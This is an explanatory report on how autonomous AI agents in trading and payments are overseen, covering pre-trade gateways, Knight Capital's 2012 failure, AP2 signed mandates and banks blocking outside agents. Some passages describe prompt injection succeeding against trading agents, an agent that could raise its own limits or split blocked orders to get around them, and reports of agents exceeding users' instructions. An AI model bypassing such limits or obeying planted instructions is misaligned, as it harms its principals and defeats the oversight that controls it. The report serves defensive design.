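# Oversight and failure correction for autonomous AI agents in markets

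## What AI agents do in markets and how their errors become losses

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, using tools such as a trading or payment interface. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents now place share orders, buy goods and do analytical work inside banks, in some cases without a person checking each action first. They will sometimes be wrong. Oversight and failure correction are the ways people keep those errors small, stop them, undo what they can, and remove the defect that caused them.

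An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given amount of something, either at a stated price or at whatever price the market offers. A broker holds customers' accounts and passes their orders on to the market. An exchange is a marketplace that matches buy orders with sell orders under published rules. A position is what a trader holds or owes in a security at a given moment, and it gains or loses value as the price moves. Settlement is when the security and the money change hands, usually a day or two after the trade.

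### Rules, goals and the person's role

Trading algorithms, the older kind of market automation, follow written rules. A common one splits a large order into small pieces and trades them through the day in proportion to expected trading volume. Programmers decided in advance what it does in each circumstance, so an engineer can look up the rule that made it sell at 10:42.

An agent starts from a goal, such as "cut my exposure to chip makers without accepting bad prices". It decides which data to look up, what counts as a bad price, how many orders to send and when the job is finished, and it adjusts its plan as results come in. No one wrote that sequence of steps in advance, so no one has tested it.

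Many firms combine the two kinds by putting a machine-learning forecast inside a rule-based system whose rules send the order. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports that practitioners mention this use of AI in trading most often. A firm can therefore say it uses AI in trading without having an agent.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sorts them by what the person still does. An operator uses AI as a tool; a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant stage, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared before they take effect, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. An observer monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed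 limits. The step from approver to observer matters most for what follows, because an error can then reach the market before any person has seen it.

### What agents do now

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a news summary, reported that 52% of financial firms were "already experimenting" with agentic AI. The figure comes from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) between October 2025 and January 2026. The 52% consists of 29% that were running pilots and 23% that described their use as "scaling" or "transforming", so fewer than one firm in four claimed to be past the trial stage. Firms chose whether to take part and rated their own adoption. The survey also counted firms rather than agents, so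 a bank with one agent sorting invoices counts as much as a bank with hundreds, and the percentage doesn't show how much money the agents can move.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 429 in production and 391 in development or experiment. About 17% (roughly 140) were agentic, and firms classed only a tenth of those as running with the human out of the loop. Ten of the 836 uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. These numbers are small, but the sample includes few responses from countries where one would expect larger ones. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 responses, while Germany supplied ten and the Netherlands eight.

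There appear to be three sources on how professional trading firms use autonomous AI, but two of them rely on the third, the FMSB review. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) reported that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial authorities, found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously. Both cite the FMSB review, which is based on discussions with FMSB's own members, who have some reason to describe their systems as well supervised. In GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate*, Johannes Kramer, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, gave his impression that firms often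 played down their use of AI in front-office trading. The claim that firms make little use of autonomous AI for trading may well be right, but it has been checked less than its appearance in three official-looking sources suggests.

Retail brokers have begun to give agents fuller autonomy. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a US broker for small investors, began letting customers connect their own agents to a dedicated account, where the agents can trade shares without the customer's input on each trade. The agent can spend only the money in that account, and the customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with a button. The company's risk disclosure warns that such strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, compared with a total customer base of 27.7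 million. Chmiel (2026), in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, cites an industry count of at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. Of these, eToro caps each agent's budget, and ThinkMarkets lets its agent place trades but not touch client funds. Some of the Robinhood accounts may be inactive, and neither the account count nor the industry count covers what the agents traded or lost.

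In shopping and payments, Breeden found that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with people still making the purchase. Technology and payment firms are working to automate the purchase too. Robinhood already offers a virtual credit card that a customer's agent can use to buy things. The customer sets the spending limit and can choose to approve each purchase.

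Inside banks, agents tend to prepare work for staff. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent monitors for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though this comparison does not isolate the agent's effect. Other banks give traders research agents that compare hedging strategies across several sources of market data.

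There is little evidence on how public bodies use AI agents. In the Cambridge survey, 34 financial regulators and central banks (28%) reported at least piloting agentic AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists market surveillance and anti-money-laundering supervision among the leading uses of AI at such authorities, but this list covers AI in general, not agents specifically.

### One misread price, five stages

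Suppose an investment firm's agent trades a share that is worth $20. A data supplier sends it an old price of $21, and the agent accepts it. The share now looks cheap, so the agent places orders for 100 shares at a time. It buys all the shares offered at a fair price and then keeps buying at higher prices. On average, it pays 50 cents a share too much and loses $50 per order.

Engineers would distinguish the fault, a defect in the system, from the failure it causes. Here the fault is that the agent accepts a price without checking its age, and this may have caused no harm for months. The failure is the run of bad purchases that begins when the agent receives an old price.

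Preventive controls act before the order leaves the firm. A hard limit blocks an action outright, whereas a soft warning can be overridden. Here the limit might be a price collar, a rule that rejects any order too far from the current market price. The collar needs its own source of prices, because if it reads the same stale feed as the agent, it will let every order through. FMSB describes such controls as gateways that sit outside the AI and act before its output reaches the market. This kind of check is called an interlock because it makes the forbidden action impossible until a stated condition is met. A mandate, which is a verifiable record of what the principal has authorised, up to what amount and until when, could also rule out the purchase, as could a person asked to approve it.

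If prevention fails, a monitoring alarm might catch the error by comparing the prices the agent pays with a second data source, or by reacting to how fast the position is growing. An alarm on losses may not go off, because each purchase looks like a profit when valued at the false price of $21.

Containment means stopping the agent. A kill switch halts one agent or all of a firm's agents at once, and it should also cancel any orders still open in the market. If an agent's buying disturbs a share's price badly enough, the exchange's circuit breaker may pause trading in that share for everyone.

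The firm then owns many shares it never wanted. Recovery means reaching a safe state, in which the system can stay stopped without losses continuing to grow. The firm may do this by selling the shares gradually, offsetting the position with another one, or asking the exchange to cancel trades that were plainly mistaken.

Finally, the firm learns from the failure. It repairs the agent so that it refuses old prices, and it reports what happened so that others can look for the same fault. This was an incident because it caused harm. If the collar had blocked every order, no money would have been lost and it would have been a near miss, but the agent would still have had the same fault.

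### A bound on the loss

The size of such an error has a simple ceiling:

loss ≤ the smaller of (a fixed cap) and (actions per second × average loss per action × seconds until the agent is stopped)

If an agent places 20 orders a second, loses $50 on each and is stopped after 90 seconds, the second quantity is 20 × $50 × 90 = $90,000. This is a ceiling only if the figures are pessimistic. The 90 seconds must run from the first bad order to the last, including the time before anyone notices.

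Each mechanism works on a particular term. The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Mechanism | Term it changes | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account holding $40,000 | Fixed cap | $40,000 |
| Limit of 2 orders a second | Actions per second | $9,000 |
| A person approves each order, one every 30 seconds | Actions per second | $150 |
| Maximum order of 20 shares instead of 100 | Average loss per action | $18,000 |
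| Automatic alarm and kill switch that act within 5 seconds | Seconds until stopped | $5,000 |

Requiring a person to approve each order gives by far the lowest ceiling on losses, even if the person wrongly approves every one, but only because it makes the agent too slow for much of what its owner wanted it to do. At full speed each second costs $1,000, so an employee who takes a minute to read an alert and stop the agent loses $60,000. A fast agent therefore needs an automatic stop, while a person reading notifications is enough for an agent that buys groceries twice a week.

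The cap is the most dependable term because it limits losses even if nobody notices an error, but whether it holds depends on what the agent is allowed to trade. Someone who buys shares with deposited money can lose only the deposit, while someone who trades futures or uses borrowed money can lose more than the account holds. Robinhood has said that support for futures is coming.

Recovery determines whether the average loss per action changes after the agent stops. In the example, the firm still holds 180,000 shares. If the price falls by a dollar while staff work out how to sell them, the firm loses another $180,000, twice the original loss. Learning makes such events less frequent but doesn't change the loss from this one.

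The formula leaves out some harms, including harm to people other than the agent's principal. FMSB considers a market-making agent that discovers, without anyone intending it, that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, a form of market manipulation, helps its real orders to trade. Because the principal makes money from this, the average loss per action is negative, and the formula leaves out the losses of the traders on the other side.

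Slow harm escapes detection for a different reason. An agent that overpays by 50 cents on each of 40 purchases a day costs its principal $7,300 in a year, but no single purchase is unusual enough to set off an alarm. The formula still holds, but the time until the agent is stopped is now a year, which nobody running the system would have assumed. In lending or pricing, the harm can also compound. The Financial Stability Board warns that biased outcomes generate new data, which then influences later decisions.

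A cap limits the loss on one account, but many agents can fail at once. If 70,000 accounts held $1,000 each, their caps would together permit a loss of $70 million. The loss on each order would also grow, since agents that misread the same price and all try to buy will bid it up against one another.

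## Limits checked before an agent's action takes effect

With an interlock, the agent can propose any order, but only a separate program, the gateway, is connected to the broker or exchange. The gateway forwards an order only if it falls within stored limits.

### How a gateway handles one order

Suppose an agent wants to buy 500 shares at up to $20.40 each. It sends the gateway a short message in a fixed format, with the account, the security, the quantity and the highest acceptable price. The gateway looks up the market price from its own source, the account's holdings, any orders still open and the limits the principal has set. Then it makes its comparisons:

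- The market price is $20.00 and the price collar is 3%, so the highest permitted price is $20.60. The order passes.
- The order is worth at most $10,200 and the cap on a single order is $15,000. The order passes.
- The account holds $92,000 of shares, has no open orders and has a cap of $100,000. The purchase would take it to $102,200, so the order fails.

If an order fails any check, the gateway drops it, logs the reason and returns a refusal to the agent. The gateway should also refuse an order when it can't compare it with a limit, for example because its price feed is down. Otherwise an outage would disable the limit.

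The gateway is deterministic, so the same order and account data always produce the same answer. An engineer can therefore test it at the boundary, with one order for $15,000 and another for $15,001. Nobody can test a limit that way if it exists only in a language model's instructions. The model also reads news, messages and web pages, some of which an attacker may have written. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of trading agents built on large language models, cites tests in which instructions planted in such material worked in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases against GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those tests used general-purpose agents, so the rate for trading agents may differ. A check that waits for a model would also be slow. TradingAgents, a popular research system, took more than four minutes per decision when Wang and Saxena timed it.

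The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the limits. If it can write to the file that holds them, it can easily get past a refusal and finish its task by raising the limit. If it has a second password for the same brokerage account, it can trade without going through the gateway. So the gateway needs its own login and credentials, and only a person should be able to edit the limits, using a system the agent can't access.

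### What the rules already require

Regulators imposed such checks on automated trading long before language models were connected to brokers. The US Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and the text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). The EU counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. It sets out detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading.

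| Control | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Block or cancel orders outside set price limits, singly and over a period |
| Maximum order | Reject orders above an appropriate size | Separate caps on the number of units and on their value |
| Message rate | No explicit cap on messages | Cap on messages that submit, change or cancel orders |
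| Repetition | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Disable the system after a set number of repeats until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Credit or capital | Reject orders that would breach pre-set totals for a customer or for the broker | Block orders that endanger the firm's own risk limits |

A limit on order size would catch an agent that types an extra zero. The repetition control helps when an agent misses a confirmation and keeps sending the same order. RTS 6 counts cancellations as messages, so an agent that has reached its message limit may be unable to withdraw its own bad orders unless the gateway reserves part of the limit for cancellations.

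Neither text sets numerical limits. The US rule requires "appropriate" limits, and RTS 6 lets each firm choose the values, so a firm can have every control in the table and set each one so loosely that it never blocks anything. In 2024, two years after a trading error at Citigroup set off a flash crash in Nordic shares, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed how firms use these controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, reports that most firms had such controls but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

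Both sets of rules apply to AI agents without mentioning them. The US duty falls on the broker, regardless of who or what composed the order. In the EU, ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer decides any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order. The definition excludes an agent that only suggests an investment to a trader, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

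The rules restrict who controls the limits. The Market Access Rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits. Under RTS 6, when a firm lets clients send orders directly to the market, only the firm may set or change the limits on those orders. ESMA expects that traders can't override a hard limit, even with a colleague's consent, unless risk and compliance staff have first reviewed the limit itself. Traders also may not avoid the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Order splitting matters more for agents, because sending smaller orders is a natural next step for a system whose order has just been blocked for being too big.

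ESMA also recommends soft warnings below the hard limits, and suggests requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss them, such as re-entering the order. This slows a person down enough to notice a mistake. An agent can re-enter an order in a moment, so a soft warning is useful only if it goes to a person.

Exchanges have their own price collars and order caps, under a related rule that the UK's FCA reproduces in *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. ESMA tells firms not to rely on these controls alone. An exchange can spot an unusual order, but it doesn't know how much a particular customer meant to spend.

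### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The software did not use AI. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

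Knight's order router, called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

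In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

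The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of staff from about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. They mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. No one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

At the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg. That server processed 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for each one long after it was filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

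The unwanted shares accumulated in a holding account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any program that could stop orders. Senior staff noticed the positions on a monitoring screen at the open. But the screen showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when volume was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from. Knight had a price control that limited orders to within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the open, including the 212.

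Knight's technology staff looked for the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The case, which Knight settled, was the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

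By the SEC's figures, Knight traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, or about 100 shares at a time, so a cap on order size would probably have stopped very little. The total position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace the holding account passed its $2 million limit in under a second, and a program tied to that limit could have blocked nearly everything that followed. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate a $2 million position would have lost $140,000. These are rough estimates, since the positions didn't grow evenly and some orders would already have been on their way. The limit would have worked even though nobody at Knight knew what was wrong, and it would also work for an agent whose reasoning no one can follow in time.

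The SEC also pointed to a simpler check, which compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, the child orders should never buy more than 1,000 in total.

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then, and Knight's own review had found that it complied. But staff had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks kept trading with leftover test data. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send bad orders. A firm's statement that it has pre-trade limits is therefore fairly weak evidence that they would work. A better test would be to feed the gateway a stream of orders like Knight's and see whether it stops them.

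### When each order passes but the total does not

Suppose a principal wants an agent to hold at most $500,000 of shares. The agent uses two brokers, each of which sends its orders to two exchanges, and no single order may exceed $50,000. The agent misreads its confirmations, concludes that its purchases have failed, and sends 60 orders of $40,000, spread evenly across the brokers and exchanges. Every order passes because it is under the $50,000 limit, even though the orders total $2.4 million.

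Adding a cumulative limit of $500,000 helps only as much as the count behind it is complete:

| Where the $500,000 limit applies | Orders that pass | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (per-order limit only) | 60 | $2,400,000 |
| At each exchange, for each broker | 48 | $1,920,000 |
| At each broker | 24 | $960,000 |
| Across both brokers | 12 | $480,000 |

Neither broker can apply the limit in the last row, because neither sees what the customer holds at the other. The Market Access Rule makes a broker add up a customer's orders, but the broker can count only those that pass through its own systems. To apply that limit, the principal would need a gateway in front of both brokers.

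Borrowing can let an agent exceed its limit even when the gateway counts every order. Suppose the brokers lend half the price of each purchase and the gateway counts only the principal's own cash. Each $40,000 order then uses up only $20,000 of the limit, so 25 orders pass instead of 12 and the agent buys $1 million of shares. A 10% fall in price costs $100,000 instead of $48,000. The gateway should count the full value of each position, including the borrowed part. It should also add short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares, to purchases rather than subtract them. Knight's purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion in total but only $350 million net, so a limit on the net figure would have missed about 95% of the total.

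Timing matters too. Before each order, the gateway should check that:

current holdings + open orders + new order ≤ limit

If the account holds $400,000, has $80,000 of open orders and proposes another $40,000, the total is $520,000, which exceeds the limit, so the gateway rejects the order. If the gateway ignored the open orders, the total would be $440,000 and the order would go through. Knight's position limits omitted open orders in this way. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order immediately after sending it. Since an agent can send several orders at once, the gateway must also check them one at a time, adding each to the total before checking the next.

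### Harm within the limits

Even a complete set of limits covers only what someone has expressed as a number. For example, a principal who holds $100,000 of shares in chip makers might ask an agent to reduce that exposure. The agent sells them all and puts the money into a technology fund that has 90% of its assets in the same companies. Every price is fair, every order is small and the total invested hasn't changed, so the gateway passes everything. The principal still has $90,000 invested in chip makers and has paid the trading costs.

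A programmer could make the gateway look up what each fund holds, which would catch this mistake but not others like it. A list of permitted securities works better because it blocks purchases that nobody anticipated. However, the agent can then buy only what someone has already vetted, which for some principals removes much of the reason for having an agent.

A cap on holdings does not prevent harmful sales. Wang and Saxena gave three language models an account with 300 shares and told them it could hold at most 600. When they added a single fake, unsourced headline about an investigation into the company, one model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case, nearly always the whole position. None of these sales came near the limit, because selling reduces holdings.

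They then simulated a market in which 400 such agents trade one stock, and counted any price fall of at least 5% as a crash. Without limits, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. When they capped each agent's holdings and stopped it from trading once its losses passed 3% of a full position, only 6% of runs crashed. The remaining crashes happened because the agents sold before any of them had lost enough to trigger the stop.

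What a limit does when it triggers mattered even more. When the researchers replaced the stop with a stop-loss, an order that sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each forced sale pushed the price down and triggered the next. The simulated share was thinly traded and the agents were deliberately simple, so these figures shouldn't be read as forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer limits that halt an agent over limits that make it sell.

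Refusing an order isn't always safe. Suppose an agent plans to buy $50,000 of one oil company's shares and sell short $50,000 of another's, so that a general fall in oil shares would have little net effect. If the gateway accepts the purchase but blocks the short sale because the agent has reached its message limit, the principal holds only the purchased shares and would lose money if oil shares fell. The gateway can avoid this by accepting or rejecting both orders together.

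### Limits in published trading agents

Wang and Saxena also looked at whether trading agents published by academics contain such limits. They started with 127 papers and kept the 15 that described a distinct trading agent in enough detail to rate. Two people used a checklist to give each agent no, partial or full credit on nine criteria. Four criteria concern market stress: foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering afterwards. The other five concern security, such as resistance to false news and planted instructions.

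None of the 60 ratings for market stress were for full credit; 21 were for partial credit and 39 for no credit. Security ratings were somewhat better, but only nine of 75 were for full credit, each because the design lacked the feature an attacker would exploit. Six schemes received partial credit for containing losses, but none had a fixed rule enforced by a program. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

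None of the seven schemes that had released their code enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. Two of the releases run model-written code directly on the user's computer, where a limit stored on the same computer would offer little protection.

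These systems are research prototypes, so it would be unfair to judge them as products. None of the seven releases can place an order. They print decisions or replay historical prices, so a gateway would have no orders to check. "No credit" means only that the paper gave no evidence of a control. The code ratings relied on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could see the researchers' earlier ratings, so the two sets aren't independent. Even so, they matched on only 39 of 63 ratings. The code scored better in 21 of the 24 mismatches, often only because it had no way to trade.

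All 15 schemes are academic designs, so they are poor evidence about the agents that banks and brokers run. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but a star is more like a bookmark and doesn't show that someone is trading with it. Anyone who connects one of these releases to a US brokerage account will be subject to the checks that the Market Access Rule requires. Those checks exist mainly to limit the broker's own exposure, so users would have to build the gateway themselves to protect their own money.

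## Proving whom an agent acts for and what it may spend

A gateway enforces the principal's limits, but the bank or shop that receives the agent's instruction usually can't see the gateway. It needs another way to tell whether a customer authorised the agent to spend the money.

### Why a shared password fails

The simplest way to let an agent into a bank account is to give it the customer's username and password. It then uses the bank's website as the customer would. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that the bank's systems then can't tell the agent from the customer, the agent has all of the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate audit trail.

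Suppose a customer asks an agent to read last month's statements and find forgotten subscriptions. The password that lets the agent read the statements also lets it make payments. If the agent pays a $900 bill twice, the bank's log shows two payments by the customer. The log would look the same if a thief had stolen the password from the company that runs the agent. To shut the agent out, the customer has to change the password, which also shuts out any other service that uses it.

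Open banking connections, which budgeting apps already use, solve part of this. The customer approves a connection that lets the app read balances and transactions but not move money, and can cancel it without changing their bank password. An agent that shops needs permission to pay as well, and that permission should specify how much, to whom and until when.

### One purchase under a signed mandate

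Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts those terms into a digitally signed mandate. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the document changes.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the authority between two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the customer will be away when the agent buys, both begin as "open" mandates, which list conditions. The agent later adds "closed" mandates for a specific basket.

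AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The purchase would go like this:

1. **Instruction.** The agent turns the customer's request into two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair, in women's size 9, from one named shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200, payable to that shop. Each expires after an hour and contains the agent's public key, so another program can't use it.
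2. **Signature.** A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the conditions to the customer, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The trusted surface signs the mandates, and the customer leaves. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen.
3. **Basket.** The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to the item and the price. The agent then writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the basket, a short code that works like a fingerprint.
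4. **Payment check.** The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the customer's card details. It checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, then releases a token that stands in for the card number and is tied to this purchase.
5. **Merchant's check.** The shop receives the token and the checkout mandates. It compares the hash with its own basket and checks the item against the customer's conditions. Its payment processor then checks that the payment belongs to this basket and takes the money.
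6. **Record.** The shop and the processor each send back a signed receipt, which they must also do if they refuse.

If the sneakers cost $201, the credential provider would refuse. A shop or credential provider must also refuse if it doesn't recognise one of the conditions, and can ask for the customer's direct approval. Ordinary deterministic code must make these checks. The mandate therefore works as an interlock, except that companies other than the principal enforce it.

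In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes and show what the customer approved, what the shop offered and what the processor charged. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how they affect the outcome.

The protocol is weaker at preventing repeated use of one mandate. If the customer had allowed two shops and the agent signed a $199 basket at each, both purchases would meet the conditions and the customer would pay $398. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt has failed. But credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates and don't have to, so preventing reuse depends largely on how well the agent's developer wrote the code that guards the agent's key.

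AP2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the cap on a payment in whole cents, so the sneaker mandate records $200 as 20000. Elsewhere, the documentation gives a cap of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A company that followed that example would read the sneaker cap as $20,000. Such mistakes are easy to fix in a draft. Google's sample agents use simulated payment services, so they show that the steps fit together but not how well the checks work against real fraud.

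### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key signed exactly this text. If the key belongs to the customer and the trusted surface works properly, the signature is strong evidence that the customer approved the conditions. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the customer. The signature then proves only that the provider's system recorded an approval, so a shop has to trust the provider. As with a gateway's limits, the provider must also keep its key out of the agent's reach.

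A signature can't show that the agent understood the request. The agent drafts the mandate, so it can get the request wrong before anyone signs. If the customer wanted a men's size 9, the agent wrote women's size 9, and the customer approved the screen without noticing, every later check would pass. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy, but this helps only if the customer reads it carefully.

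A signature also cannot show that nobody manipulated the agent. AP2's list of threats includes hidden instructions that lead an agent to choose malicious products or buy badly, and AP2 relies on the mandate to limit the damage. This works well for the sneakers, because the customer has fixed the item, the shop and the top price. But if the mandate allows any gift under $200 from any of 50 shops, a manipulated agent could pay $199 for something worth $20, and every signature would be valid. A narrow mandate protects the customer much better but, like a list of permitted securities, leaves the agent little to choose.

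### The card networks' schemes

The card networks are building similar systems. Mastercard developed its Verifiable Intent framework with Google and designed it to work with AP2. Mastercard and Google have both contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group's payments working group.

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. The customer approves a budget and other conditions, and the system issues a token that the agent uses to obtain a substitute for the card number. The main difference, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, is that the card issuer receives the customer's conditions before the agent buys anything. In AP2's example, the issuer may learn of them only when the agent asks to pay. Earlier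 notice gives the issuer more time to spot a problem, but American Express has no live integrations yet, as ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) noted.

A mandate with a $500 monthly budget doesn't show how much an agent has already spent, so someone has to keep a running total across repeat purchases. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has drafted a framework that proposes a shared record for this, which shops, card issuers and others can consult and update. The draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026.

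### Know your agent

"Know your customer" rules require financial firms to establish who their clients are. "Know your agent" extends the idea to software, and means establishing which agent sent an instruction, who runs it and for whom it acts. The chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, raised the issue in October 2026.

The payments industry has no common way to identify agents yet. EMVCo may add "know your agent" features and a marker for transactions that involve an agent to later publications. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer. AP2 leaves identification to other protocols because it is designed to constrain untrusted agents.

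A shop using AP2 can check that the agent signing the basket has the key the customer approved. This check doesn't show which model the agent uses, and the provider could replace the model overnight and keep the same key. Knowing the agent would be useful to a bank because it could then block one faulty version without blocking every customer's agent. A register of agents would have to record versions as well as names to make this possible.

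### What the banks did in October 2026

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can carry out tasks for its user. Over the following weeks several large US financial firms restricted outside agents. The table combines reports from the National Law Review, IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

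| Firm | What it did | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refused to let outside agents act in customer accounts; still lets customers share data through open banking providers | Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, on 13 October, and a spokeswoman |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked unauthorised agents from logging in; is building connections that can read data but not move money | Its chief executive, Rick Wurster |
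| Citigroup | Does not let outside agents log in or make transactions; allows limited read-only access | Company statement |
| Bank of America | Limited agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable; wants a person to approve money leaving an account | Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, on 14 October |
| Morgan Stanley | Began blocking outside agents from its platforms | Unnamed sources, through Axios |

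Under its online terms from 24 November, Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, though it didn't ban agents outright.

Banks' blocking of AI agents is better documented than the misbehaviour that supposedly prompted it. On 22 October Axios, citing unnamed people, reported that banks had found agents in customer accounts, that some had contacted call centres, and that some appeared to exceed their users' instructions. Two unnamed people then told Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but this doesn't confirm the misbehaviour. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News found no confirmed customer losses in either report, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* concluded that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

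The only figure comes from Schwab, which blocks between ten and twenty or so attempts by agents a week, a tiny number for a firm with $13.3 trillion of client assets. But that count leaves out any agent that Schwab mistook for the customer.

The banks present all this as protection for customers. Their case is strong for shared passwords, because a bank that can't tell an agent from a thief has good reason to block both.

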